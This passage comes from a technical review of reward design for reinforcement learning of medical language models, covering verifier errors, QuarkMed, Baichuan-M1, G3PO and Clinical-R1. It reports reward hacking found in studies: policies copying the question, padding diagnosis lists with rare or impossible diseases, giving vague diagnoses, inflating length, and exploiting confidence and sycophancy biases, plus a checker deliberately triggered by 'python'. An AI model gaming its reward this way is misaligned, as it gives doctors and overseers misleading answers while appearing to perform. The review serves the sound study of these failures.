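| Exact matching | 70.5% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the 8B policy's average accuracy on seven medical and biology tests from 55.4% to 59.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.9% (64.4% in the conference version). For the 70B policy, reinforcement learning added 2.4 points. It helped most when the policy had first learned to write long reasoning, adding 3.6 points to a five-test average, compared with 1.1 points for a policy that had learned to answer directly.

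These results don't show how much the verifier contributed. The main ablations varied the reasoning style and the training algorithm but kept the reward the same, and all seven tests are multiple-choice. Chen and colleagues also found that further training could make the model worse. AlphaMed, which uses a simpler letter-matching reward, has since outperformed HuatuoGPT-o1, including in *G3PO* (2026), where HuatuoGPT-o1 was competitive on only one of four medical benchmarks.

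### What a 5% error rate does

A verifier that is right about 95% of the time can still reward many wrong answers if the policy is usually wrong. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and the verifier misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It would then reward 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones.

- It accepts 95 of the 100 right answers.
- It accepts 45 of the 900 wrong answers.
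- Of the 140 answers it rewards, 45 are wrong, or 32%.

If half of the answers were right, only 5% of the rewarded ones would be wrong. The problem is therefore worst on hard questions, the kind that Chen and colleagues' filters were designed to keep. Under GRPO, a question that the policy can't answer at all should have no effect on training. But this verifier would accept at least one answer in 34% of groups of eight wrong answers, and a wrong answer that is the only one accepted gets the same large advantage as a single right one.

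Whether such errors ruin the training depends on their pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors. They write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one. The difference between them,

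$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

is the signal that remains for training. In the example it is 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. So even though a third of the rewarded answers are wrong, right answers still do much better on average, and the random errors mostly slow the learning. In one mathematics experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% without the reversals.

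Errors that the policy can trigger are far more harmful, because training reinforces whatever triggers them. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers made the checker accept wrong answers when the word "python" appeared. Accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker and 0.6% with the altered one.

This distinction also affects the comparison with exact matching. According to Gupta and Joshi, rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model-based verifiers tend to accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures combine the two kinds of error, so they don't show whether exact matching made mostly false rejections. If it did, the policy missed many rewards it deserved but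 had fewer false rewards to exploit. Exact matching can still give false rewards, because a pattern search also accepts a response that mentions the reference answer only to rule it out. The later system QuarkMed applies fixed rules first for some of its questions.

### Copied questions, padded lists and vague diagnoses

In a preliminary experiment for *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025) used the three-billion-parameter version of the HuatuoGPT-o1 verifier as the only reward, and the policy learned to repeat the question instead of answering it. One question asked for the diagnosis of a man with a dark, hairy patch on his chest. The reference answer was Becker's nevus, a kind of birthmark, but the policy copied the question word for word and the verifier gave the copy 0.98 out of 1.

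Having a stronger model score samples throughout training can catch this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this mainly in mathematics, with GPT-4o scoring answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Late in training, GPT-4o's scores fell steeply and no longer matched the policy's reward. The method works only if the stronger model doesn't have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar problems in graders that apply written rubrics.

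Copying the question is easy to spot, but diagnosis also allows exploits that look like caution. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7B policy with GRPO on 959 pathology cases. The policy reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, ranks up to ten possible diagnoses by likelihood, and requests further tests. A simulator supplies the results, and the policy gives a final diagnosis. A 32B model acts as the verifier.

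If the reward is 1 whenever the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list, adding an entry never lowers the reward. The policy learned to add rare diseases to every list because they were occasionally right. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for a patient of that sex. It also gave categories so broad that the verifier matched them to many different diseases. For a patient with liver cancer, "malignant tumor" is correct but too vague for a doctor to choose a treatment.

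Hua and colleagues added two checks to the verifier's instructions. The first, conflict detection, looks for diagnoses that plainly contradict the true one, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer, and for diseases that don't exist. The second uses the differential diagnosis in the original case report, a list of similar diseases that the pathologists had considered, all of them wrong except the true diagnosis. A specific diagnosis should match only one entry on that list, so if a candidate fits most of them, the verifier treats it as too vague. An answer that fails either check earns no credit for diagnosis and loses 0.3 points. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a list, so the verifier couldn't run the vagueness check on the other 60%.

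They also replaced the binary reward for the list. If the right diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *n*, the policy earns

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it earns 0 if the right diagnosis is missing. The setting τ controls how the credit is spread over the positions. The team used 0.8 for the first list and 1.5 once test results were available. The formula gives these rewards:

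| Position of the right diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only entry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Second of ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |

At the lower setting, moving the right diagnosis from second to first place more than triples the reward, but adding seven more diseases below it lowers the reward by less than 0.02. The formula therefore gives a much stronger incentive to rank the right diagnosis first than to shorten the list. The experiment shows a similar pattern.

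| Reward for the diagnosis | Right diagnosis in first list | Average length of first list | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.4% | 9.56 | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 8.66 | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 7.25 | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 7.39 | 38.2% |

The combined setting shortened the lists by about two entries and raised final accuracy by 6.8 points. Every version compared included the two checks, so those gains come from the ranking formula, and it is unknown how much the checks reduced padding and vagueness. The test scores could also miss some vagueness, since the instructions let graders accept "a close approximation" of the true diagnosis and don't use the rejected diagnoses.

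A sample case suggests that the problem persisted. A 96-year-old woman has a growth on her eyelid that is Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer caused by the virus HHV-8. The trained policy lists ten possible diagnoses, and Kaposi sarcoma isn't among them. Eight begin with "metastatic", including the catch-all "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is benign and doesn't spread. The policy's request for molecular tests specifies only "FISH, PCR, etc.", which are general laboratory methods. The simulator, which has access to the true diagnosis, returns positive results for HHV-8. The policy then gives the correct diagnosis, but little of that success can be credited to its choice of tests.

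Better checking also required more compute. The verifier took up four of the team's eight GPUs. A 7B verifier cut the compute needed for judging by nearly half, but it made serious errors in counting and matching.

*MedUPS* (2026) makes vagueness part of the score. Its judge model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it is correct, as specific as the reference, grounded in the case and complete:

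$$R = \frac{3\,s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{specific}} + 2\,s_{\text{grounded}} + s_{\text{complete}}}{14}$$

An answer that is too vague but otherwise perfect scores 12/14, or 0.86. A specific but wrong answer scores at most 8/14, or 0.57. If the judge always accepts the vague answer as correct, a policy scores higher on average by being vague unless its specific guess is right at least two-thirds of the time. The developers chose the weights in advance and didn't test others, so it isn't clear whether the penalty for vagueness is large enough.

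### Mixing multiple-choice and open questions

After the 3B verifier failed, Qiu and colleagues tried a cruder score for open questions and mixed these questions with multiple-choice ones, whose rewards are reliable. They expected the multiple-choice rewards to keep training stable and the open questions to add variety. A multiple-choice answer received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The reward for an open answer was its Jaccard similarity to the reference, which is the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined.

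This score is sometimes obviously wrong. "Administer intravenous normal saline" gets 0 against the reference "IV NS", which means the same thing. "Penicillamine" gets 0 because the reference misspells the drug's name. The score also favors short answers. A two-word diagnosis that matches the reference exactly scores 1, but a sentence of ten distinct words that includes the same diagnosis scores 0.2.

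The team trained three small models with a variant of GRPO. The open questions came from HuatuoGPT-o1's set. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Training questions | Number | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 65.2% | 70.8% |
| Multiple-choice only | 18,600 | 57.2% | 69.8% | 71.6% |
| Open only | 16,000 | 40.2% | 68.3% | 68.8% |
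| Both | 34,600 | 59.8% | 72.4% | 71.8% |

The mixture did best for all three models, though by only 0.2 points for the newest, Qwen3-4B. But it also contained almost twice as many questions as either set alone. When Qiu and colleagues kept the number of questions at 18,600 and converted multiple-choice questions into open ones, which are scored less reliably, the 7B model's average fell from 69.8% to 66.5% with about half converted and to 63.1% with all converted. The benefit of the mixture therefore seems to come from the additional questions.

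The mixture was less useful for open answers. On 1,000 held-out open questions graded by GPT-4o, the 7B model scored 54.0% after multiple-choice training alone and 54.4% after mixed training in which word overlap was scored as either 0 or 1. Its answers after mixed training averaged fewer than seven tokens. On a sample of 100 HealthBench conversations, where patients need explanations, the main mixed version scored 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the untrained model and 0.74 for the model trained only on multiple-choice questions.

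Replacing word overlap with a different verifier model raised the score on the held-out questions to 60.1%, and the average answer grew to 368 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because GPT-4o tends to favor long answers. But the longer answers may have been better, or may have had more chances to mention the reference answer. With GPT-4o as the only grader, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

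## QuarkMed: fixed rules first, learned scores second

A verifier model recognises correct answers that string matching misses, but a policy can learn to exploit it. Alibaba tried to limit that risk in QuarkMed, its 32-billion-parameter medical model, by using fixed rules wherever a program could check the answer. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first trains on questions with known answers. The second adds users' health questions, which have no answer key, and relies on learned scores.

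### Stage one: exams, tests, diagnoses and prescriptions

The team first fine-tuned the policy on about 700 annotated examples so that it could reason and write answers in a machine-readable format. The team then trained it on four kinds of task with GRPO, sampling 32 answers per question.

| Task | Training questions | Fixed rule | Model used too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 27,000 | Exact match with the answer | No |
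| Choosing tests | 16,000 | Keyword match | No |
| Diagnosis | 16,000 | Match of the disease code | Yes |
| Prescribing | 10,000 | Extraction of the drug names | Yes |

The disease codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A separate reward covers format.

Li and colleagues give the rules precedence because rule-based scores are objective and stable, which should prevent reward hacking. But rules also reject good answers, so a verifier model handles mismatches caused by synonyms, broader or narrower disease names, and incomplete labels. An incomplete label is presumably a record that omits one of the patient's diagnoses, which would make a correct answer look wrong. The team samples eight judgements from the verifier to make its score more accurate.

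The QuarkMed report doesn't specify how the rule and the model interact. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested one possible arrangement in mathematics, in which a model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. The rules in that study were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they missed 14% of correct answers on average. Adding a small model as a second check raised accuracy across six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter. Accuracy rose more, by 3.6 points, on general science questions, where the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers.

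This order protects correct answers better than it prevents reward hacking. Once the rule accepts an answer, the model can't overturn the decision. But a wrong answer fails the rule and goes to the model, which may accept it. In the mathematics study, policies exploited some of the verifier models used this way, particularly those the researchers had fine-tuned for verification. A policy could also exploit keyword matching by ordering more tests to match more keywords, unless the reward penalizes unnecessary tests. Li and colleagues don't mention such a penalty.

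### One diagnosis, four answers

Suppose a patient has predominantly allergic asthma (code J45.0). The policy writes four answers: the exact diagnosis with its code, the synonym "atopic asthma" without a code, the broader category "asthma" (J45), and an incorrect diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (J44.9).

Scoring the third answer requires a measure of how close two diseases are. ICD codes provide one because each belongs to a three-character category, a block of related categories and a chapter (*Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, 2026). Li and colleagues don't publish their values for partial matches, so this example uses a scale from *Dr. Assistant* (2026), a system for diagnostic questioning. The scale gives 1 for the same code, 0.8 for the same first four characters, 0.6 for the same category, 0.4 for the same block, 0.2 for the same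 first letter and 0 otherwise. The table shows each answer's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Answer | Code rule alone | Rule, plus a model for synonyms | Synonyms and partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predominantly allergic asthma, J45.0 | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.96) |
| "Atopic asthma", no code | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.96) |
| Asthma, J45 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.6 (−0.58) |
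| COPD, J44.9 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.4 (−1.35) |

With the rule alone, training discourages the correct synonym as strongly as it discourages COPD. A model that recognises synonyms fixes this, and partial credit then gives the vague answer a higher score than the wrong one.

Partial credit can also reinforce a wrong disease. If one answer names COPD and the other three name heart failure, which is in another chapter, COPD scores 0.4 and the others score 0. Its advantage is +1.73, the same as the exact diagnosis had under the code rule. Asthma and COPD are close in the classification, but a long-acting bronchodilator without a steroid is a standard treatment for COPD and dangerous in asthma. A judge model could avoid this by comparing the meaning of the two diagnoses. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses such a comparison, with weights of 1.0 for a full match, 0.85 for a match on the core diagnosis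 and 0.50 for a partial match, before applying a threshold.

### A gain of three points

Combining rules with a model improved QuarkMed's diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone. Li and colleagues tested synonyms, hierarchies and incomplete labels together, so any of them could account for the gain. Hierarchies may be the least likely source, because partial credit for hospital billing codes slightly lowered accuracy in the Mayo Clinic and University of Illinois experiments.

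The report omits the accuracy of both versions, the number of test cases and any error bars, all of which matter for a difference this small. With 1,000 test cases and accuracy around 86%, two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more about one time in twenty, if their errors were independent. With 200 cases, they would differ by about 7 points or more equally often. It's also unclear who or what graded the test. If the same verifier model did, the policy trained on its judgements had an advantage.

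Li and colleagues state that the hybrid verifiers reduced reward hacking compared with preference scores alone, but they give no figures or examples to support this.

After stage one, QuarkMed's first diagnosis was right 86% of the time on the team's own test, compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The finished model averaged 71.4% on 14 mostly public tests, against 69.0% for Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. Its largest lead was on DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnosis from patient cases (61.9% against 52.2%), and it was slightly behind on MedQA. This fits a reward centred on diagnosis, although QuarkMed's training on medical texts could also explain it.

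### Stage two: learning from comparisons

The second stage uses about 60,000 reasoning prompts and 20,000 general ones from user logs. The team favored prompts whose sampled answers received widely different scores, because GRPO learns from those differences. Preference reward models provide two of the four learned scores, honesty and helpfulness.

These models learn from annotators' choices between two answers, A and B. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between the answers' scores, *r*, into a probability:

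$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model to minimise −log *P* for the choice the annotators made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotators prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and training changes the model more when they chose B.

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is medically correct. When annotators compare two dangerous answers, they still choose the less bad one.

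QuarkMed's four scorers learn from different material:

- **Honesty**, which here means medical accuracy. Checking facts by hand is expensive, so the team first trained a model to reason about an answer's accuracy and give it a score. That model ranked further answers, and the team trained the preference reward model on the resulting pairs together with pairs that people had labelled. Answers with wrong or ambiguous scores went back to annotators.
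- **Helpfulness.** Several models answered tens of thousands of real user prompts, and annotators chose between the answers.
- **Consistency** between the reasoning and the final summary. A large model labelled the first examples, and the team corrected and extended them in several rounds.
- **Compliance** with rules of style and format. A general verifier model receives the rules in its prompt, so the team can add a rule without collecting new comparisons.

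Medical accuracy is hard to learn from comparisons. In a follow-up from the Quark project, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, found that experts saw no clear difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs. Developers usually discard these ties, which leaves mostly easy pairs. Xu and colleagues kept some and added a loss meant to bring the two scores together:

$$L_{\text{same}} = -\log \sigma(|r_1 - r_2|)$$

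Here σ is the function that turns a difference into a probability. As printed, this loss shrinks as the gap grows, which is the opposite of the stated aim, so a minus sign is probably missing. In the experiments, adding 500 ties to 3,500 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on conversations from 76.7% to 79.6%, but adding 1,000 lowered it to 74.6%.

### Why longer or more confident answers can win

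Xu and colleagues note that people tend to prefer fluent, readable answers, which are not necessarily correct or safe. Their annotators favored shorter answers when judging correctness and longer ones when judging completeness. Training on a simple mixture of these judgements can make a reward model favor longer answers, so the team balanced the answer lengths in its training pairs.

Even a small preference for longer answers can distort training. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The formula fits this best when the longer answer scores 0.41 higher. Now suppose GRPO samples eight equally accurate answers, four long and four short, whose scores differ only because of length. Length then determines the whole update. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each long answer gets an advantage of +1 and each short one −1, whether the gap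 is 0.41 or 4.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters favor answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will also score agreement higher, and optimization can then amplify this bias. Agreeing with a patient's mistaken belief about a drug may harm the patient.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference reward models on mathematics and general knowledge. When "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. A medical policy trained on such scores would learn to state uncertain answers without a hedge, so doctors would lose a useful warning.

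Developers have partly corrected the preference for length. Fein and colleagues found it in an older reward model, but several newer ones penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), penalising length is most likely to strengthen the preference for flattery and expressed confidence. Annotators aren't always the source of a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models chose vague or jargon-filled answers to general questions far more often than people did.

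The QuarkMed team monitored answers for inflated length. During training, it labelled new answers from the policy and used them to update the helpfulness model. This should correct an exploit once annotators notice it, though Li and colleagues don't report how often that happened. The follow-up describes a related failure with a different reward, which counted how many medical points an answer covered. The policy wrote long, repetitive text to trigger keyword matches, so the team added a penalty for text with little information.

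### Combining the four scores

Li and colleagues give no formula for combining the scores. They write that each answer went to "the appropriate reward models or the General Verifier", which suggests that the scorer depended on the prompt. They compared the result with that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new answers during training.

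| Model | Overall (of 5) | Honesty (of 3) | Harmlessness (of 3) | Comprehensiveness (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.60 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 2.60 |
| QuarkMed with DPO | 3.49 | 2.16 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| QuarkMed with GRPO | 3.84 | 2.40 | 2.88 | 2.56 |

GRPO had the best overall score but the least comprehensive answers. An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so the honesty reward may have favored leaving things out. The table doesn't include results for the model before stage two, so readers can't tell from it how much the learned scores changed the model.

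The follow-up does specify a method. Before training, Xu and colleagues measure each score's mean and standard deviation on answers from the fine-tuned policy. They use these fixed values to put all the scores on one scale, so that a score with a wide range can't dominate the others. Each score's weight then changes during training. It rises when the policy is far below its target on that score, and when the average confidence in that quality falls below 0.5. It falls when the score duplicates others. For example, if two scores always move together and are unrelated to the rest, each one's weight is halved.

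On 100 hard cases, senior physicians compared this method with one that forced every score to contribute equally. They found 9 severe errors with the new method and 21 with the equal-contribution one. They preferred the new method's answer in 32 cases and the other's in 15, and judged 53 to be ties. The equal-contribution method was a weak baseline because its weights swung back and forth during training and some skills collapsed. The researchers didn't report the same comparison against ordinary fixed weights.

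Good weights can't make up for an unreliable score. The follow-up also includes a verifier model that checks individual claims against retrieved medical documents. It correctly classified 92% of the correct claims but only 35% of the incorrect ones, so most false claims would have passed.

### Baichuan-M1

Another Chinese company, Baichuan, had made the same division earlier in 2025. *Baichuan-M1* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that uses fixed rules for questions with a verifiable answer, such as a diagnosis recorded in a textbook or case history, and a preference reward model for the rest. The company considers the rules more reliable than the reward model.

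To guard against reward hacking, Baichuan built expert judgement from different fields into the comparisons that trained the reward model, and delayed the use of that model. In the first of three training stages, the policy writes a chain of reasoning, and its reward is the log of the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. If one chain makes the right diagnosis 40% likely and another makes it 10% likely, the first scores 1.39 higher. This stage has no separate scoring model for the policy to exploit, but the reward depends on the reference wording, so reasoning that leads to a synonym may score too low.

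The second stage trains directly on preference pairs. Only the third stage uses the reward model's scores, through Proximal Policy Optimization. The finished model averaged 72.2% on 22 medical tests, ahead of a general model five times its size (70.5%) and behind GPT-4o (75.0%). Baichuan didn't test the model without either precaution or report whether hacking occurred, so the results don't show whether the precautions worked. Its later models, Baichuan-M2 and M3, use rubrics.

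### G3PO: correctness first, preference second

QuarkMed and Baichuan-M1 mostly use rules and preferences on different questions. *G3PO*, published in November 2026 by researchers at IBM and Dublin City University, uses both on the same answer. A fixed rule first checks whether the answer is correct. A process reward model then scores the reasoning steps, and the researchers treat this score as a preference signal. They rank all the correct answers above all the wrong ones and use the step score only to order the answers within each of those two sets. For an answer with rank ρ in a group of *G*, the advantage is

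$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

In a group of eight answers, G3PO gives the top answer +2 and each subsequent answer 0.57 less than the one before. In the case of the man with painful urination, three of the eight answers named *Chlamydia*, and one of those three invented a discharge. A binary reward gave all three +1.29. If the process reward model detects the invented discharge, G3PO gives that answer +0.86 and the best of the three +2.

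A drawback of the ranking is that it can reinforce wrong answers. In this group, the best-reasoned wrong answer is fourth and gets +0.29, so training makes it more likely. If only one of the eight answers is correct, three wrong answers have positive advantages, the highest being +1.43. If all eight are wrong, the process reward model's scores alone determine which half is reinforced. GRPO with a binary reward would get no learning signal when all eight are wrong, and would discourage every wrong answer in the other two cases.

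The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions. They compared G3PO with GRPO and with GOPO, a ranking method. All three used a format reward. Beyond that, GRPO used only the correctness check, and GOPO used only the process reward model. For the open questions, Claude Opus 5 graded 2,242 answers against rubrics. "Risk of bias" below means judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could distort its results.

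| Training signal | Medical exams | Risk of bias | Open medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 62.7% | 57.7% | 45.4% |
| Preference only (GOPO) | No usable answers | 54.7% | 19.1% |
| Both (G3PO) | 65.2% | 59.5% | 48.1% |

Combining the two signals did better than using either alone on all three averages. Without a check on correctness, the policy's exam answers were impossible to parse or inconclusive. The gain on open-ended questions is notable because the policy had trained only on multiple-choice questions, but a single judge model graded the open-ended answers.

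The researchers compared ranking with weighted sums only in mathematics, where G3PO averaged 42.1% and the best weighted sum 39.5%. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, averaged 37.6%. These medical results therefore don't show that ranking is the best way to combine the signals.

Ranking also reduced the damage from reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the researchers tripled the length of training in mathematics, the process reward model's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers grew from 395 tokens to 740, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With a plain sum of the two rewards, the score rose further, to 0.91, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

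Correctness-first ranking depends entirely on the correctness check. If a rule rejects "atopic asthma" because the code is missing, G3PO ranks that answer below every accepted one, however good its reasoning. With a weighted sum, a high reasoning score could offset some of the loss. Correctness-first ranking therefore suits multiple-choice answers better than free-text diagnoses, where the check is often wrong.

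## Clinical-R1, MedCalc-R1 and an imaging adviser: rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

G3PO used a trained process reward model to score its reasoning steps, but three other projects used simpler scores. Clinical-R1 checks for required sections and cross-references, an imaging adviser compares the reasoning with experts' explanations, and MedCalc-R1 checks the formula behind a calculation. In all three, rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer produced more accurate answers than rewarding the answer alone.

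Developers often describe the goal of such scores as coherent reasoning, meaning that the steps are consistent with one another and the answer follows from them. Reasoning can be coherent even if its steps are false or unsupported by a cited source. MedAgent-R1 does reward support from a cited source.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCALC-R1*, give the case of a 59-year-old woman with kidney disease who weighs 44 kg and has a blood creatinine of 4.2 mg/dL. The task is to estimate her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that doctors use to set drug doses. An argument might run:

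> The formula is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). She is 59, weighs 44 kg and has a creatinine of 4.2. Her clearance is therefore 81 × 44 ÷ 302.4 = 11.8 mL/min.

The argument is coherent because its steps agree with one another and the answer follows from them. But the answer is wrong because the calculation omits the factor of 0.85 that the formula includes for women. The correct answer is 10.0.

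Before any medical training, a three-billion-parameter model made the opposite kind of mistake on this case. It used the right formula, including the 0.85, and the right rule for a patient of normal weight, which is to take the lower of her actual and ideal weights. But it then used an ideal weight of 60 kg, the higher of the two, and answered 12.76, although its own figures come to 13.66. A score based only on coherence would be higher for the argument with the wrong formula.

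### Clinical-R1: sections and cross-references

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, wanted to reward accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness without human annotators or a judge model. Their variant of GRPO, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), uses only fixed rules:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

- *r*_accuracy is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise.
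- *r*_reasoning is 1 if the response has a diagnosis section and a conclusion in the required tags, and the diagnosis section separates an intuitive part ("System 1") from an analytical part ("System 2"). It rises to 1.5 if the conclusion refers back to the diagnosis section, and is 0 if the layout is wrong.
- *r*_consistency is the share of the response's tokens that are on task, and not, for example, in another language.

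Gu and colleagues expect the two-part layout and the half-point for a cross-reference to encourage faithfulness and comprehensiveness, although the formula has no separate term for either. The layout follows a psychological account in which physicians form a quick hypothesis and then check it.

A response could earn the point for layout with two headings and a sentence under each. The layout rule resembles the "logic" score that Ma and colleagues describe, which actually checks format. The cross-reference rule detects a link between the conclusion and the earlier text, but doesn't check whether that text is true or supports the conclusion. The consistency rule, despite its name, detects stray text and would miss a contradiction.

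In one of the paper's examples, a 77-year-old woman has lymphoma and had radiation therapy for breast cancer years earlier. The question is which risk factor is responsible for the lymphoma, and the correct answer is the radiation. A model trained with ordinary GRPO called radiation "a big risk factor" and then chose the breast cancer. That answer doesn't follow from the reasoning but does refer back to something in it, so it might have earned the bonus if the response had used the right tags.

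The weight of 10 keeps accuracy dominant only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Clinical-R1 samples five answers per question. Suppose all five have the required layout, two are right, and only one of the right ones has a cross-reference. That answer gets an advantage of +1.27 and the other right one gets +1.17, so the bonus has little effect. If all five are right and only one has a cross-reference, that answer gets +2.00 and the others get −0.50, so the half-point bonus alone determines the update.

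Gu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on MedQA and tested it on three benchmarks. Their standard GRPO setup rewards accuracy and a general reasoning format. They first trained some versions to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's answers to about 5,000 of the questions.

| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 49.9% | 12.6% |
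| CRPO | 52.4% | 55.1% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers, then GRPO | 51.1% | 48.9% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers, then CRPO (Clinical-R1-3B) | 53.1% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

CRPO beat GRPO on every test, by between 2 and 9 points. The largest gains were on MedMCQA, which was not in the training data. All versions did poorly on MedXpertQA, where guessing yields about 10%. CRPO changed both the layout and the reward, so the gains could come from writing in two stages, the cross-reference bonus, or both.

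Two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5, also judged the reasoning by counting features in each answer. Without DeepSeek-R1's answers, CRPO averaged 1.06 unsupported claims per MedQA answer and GRPO averaged 1.21. The untrained model averaged 0.69, and every trained version made more unsupported claims than it did on all three benchmarks. Part of the increase arose because the trained versions made more claims of every kind. For each accurate, relevant claim on MedQA, CRPO's answers had 0.11 unsupported claims, the same as the untrained model's, while GRPO's had 0.18.

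### Thought or expected phrases?

To measure comprehensiveness, the judges counted four behaviors: backtracking, checking the answer, setting subgoals and working backward from a possible answer. On MedQA, backtracking rose from 0.76 instances per answer with GRPO to 1.18 with CRPO. The reward doesn't score backtracking directly, so the policy wasn't simply repeating phrases that earned points under a rule. In the lymphoma case, the model trained with CRPO sorted the options into causes, background and symptoms before choosing radiation, the kind of analysis the layout was meant to produce.

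Still, a judge that counts instances may count "let me check" as a check even if nothing depends on it. Longer answers have more room for such phrases, and CRPO's answers were longer than GRPO's. A more direct test would be to change a finding in the diagnosis section and see whether the conclusion changes. Gu and colleagues didn't run one, and they acknowledge that the judges' assessments may differ from people's. The rule therefore measures whether an expected structure is present. The accuracy results suggest that the structure helps a small model, but not that the model relies on what it writes there.

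Training could also become unstable, especially without DeepSeek-R1's answers as a starting point, because the policy moved away from its reference copy too quickly.

### The imaging adviser: resemblance to experts' reasoning

A reward that compares a model's reasoning with an expert's explanation is more specific than one that checks only layout. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes Appropriateness Criteria, guidelines on which scans suit more than 4,000 clinical scenarios. According to ACR's *AC Update Regards Lung Diseases*, a procedure is appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to justify it. The panels that write the guidelines explain their ratings, and Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) used these explanations as reference reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*.

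They collected about 1,800 combinations of a condition, a scenario and a procedure, covering 30 conditions. A language model condensed each explanation into short factual claims, with people checking for errors. The policy, an 8B Llama model, had to explain its reasoning and rate each procedure as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. The researchers trained it with GRPO and compared three rewards, each alongside a point for format:

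- **Answer only.** The policy earns 1 for the right rating and 0 otherwise.
- **Language-model grader.** A 1.8-billion-parameter model adds a score from 0 to 1. It compares the reasoning with the ACR's and considers shared concepts, logical consistency and use of evidence.
- **Embedding similarity times correctness.** An embedding is a vector that represents a sentence's meaning. The program finds the closest match in the policy's reasoning for each of the *N* reference sentences, averages the similarities and multiplies the result by 1 or 0:

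$$R_{\text{joint}} = [\text{rating correct}] \times \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(e_i^{\text{reference}}, e_j^{\text{policy}})$$

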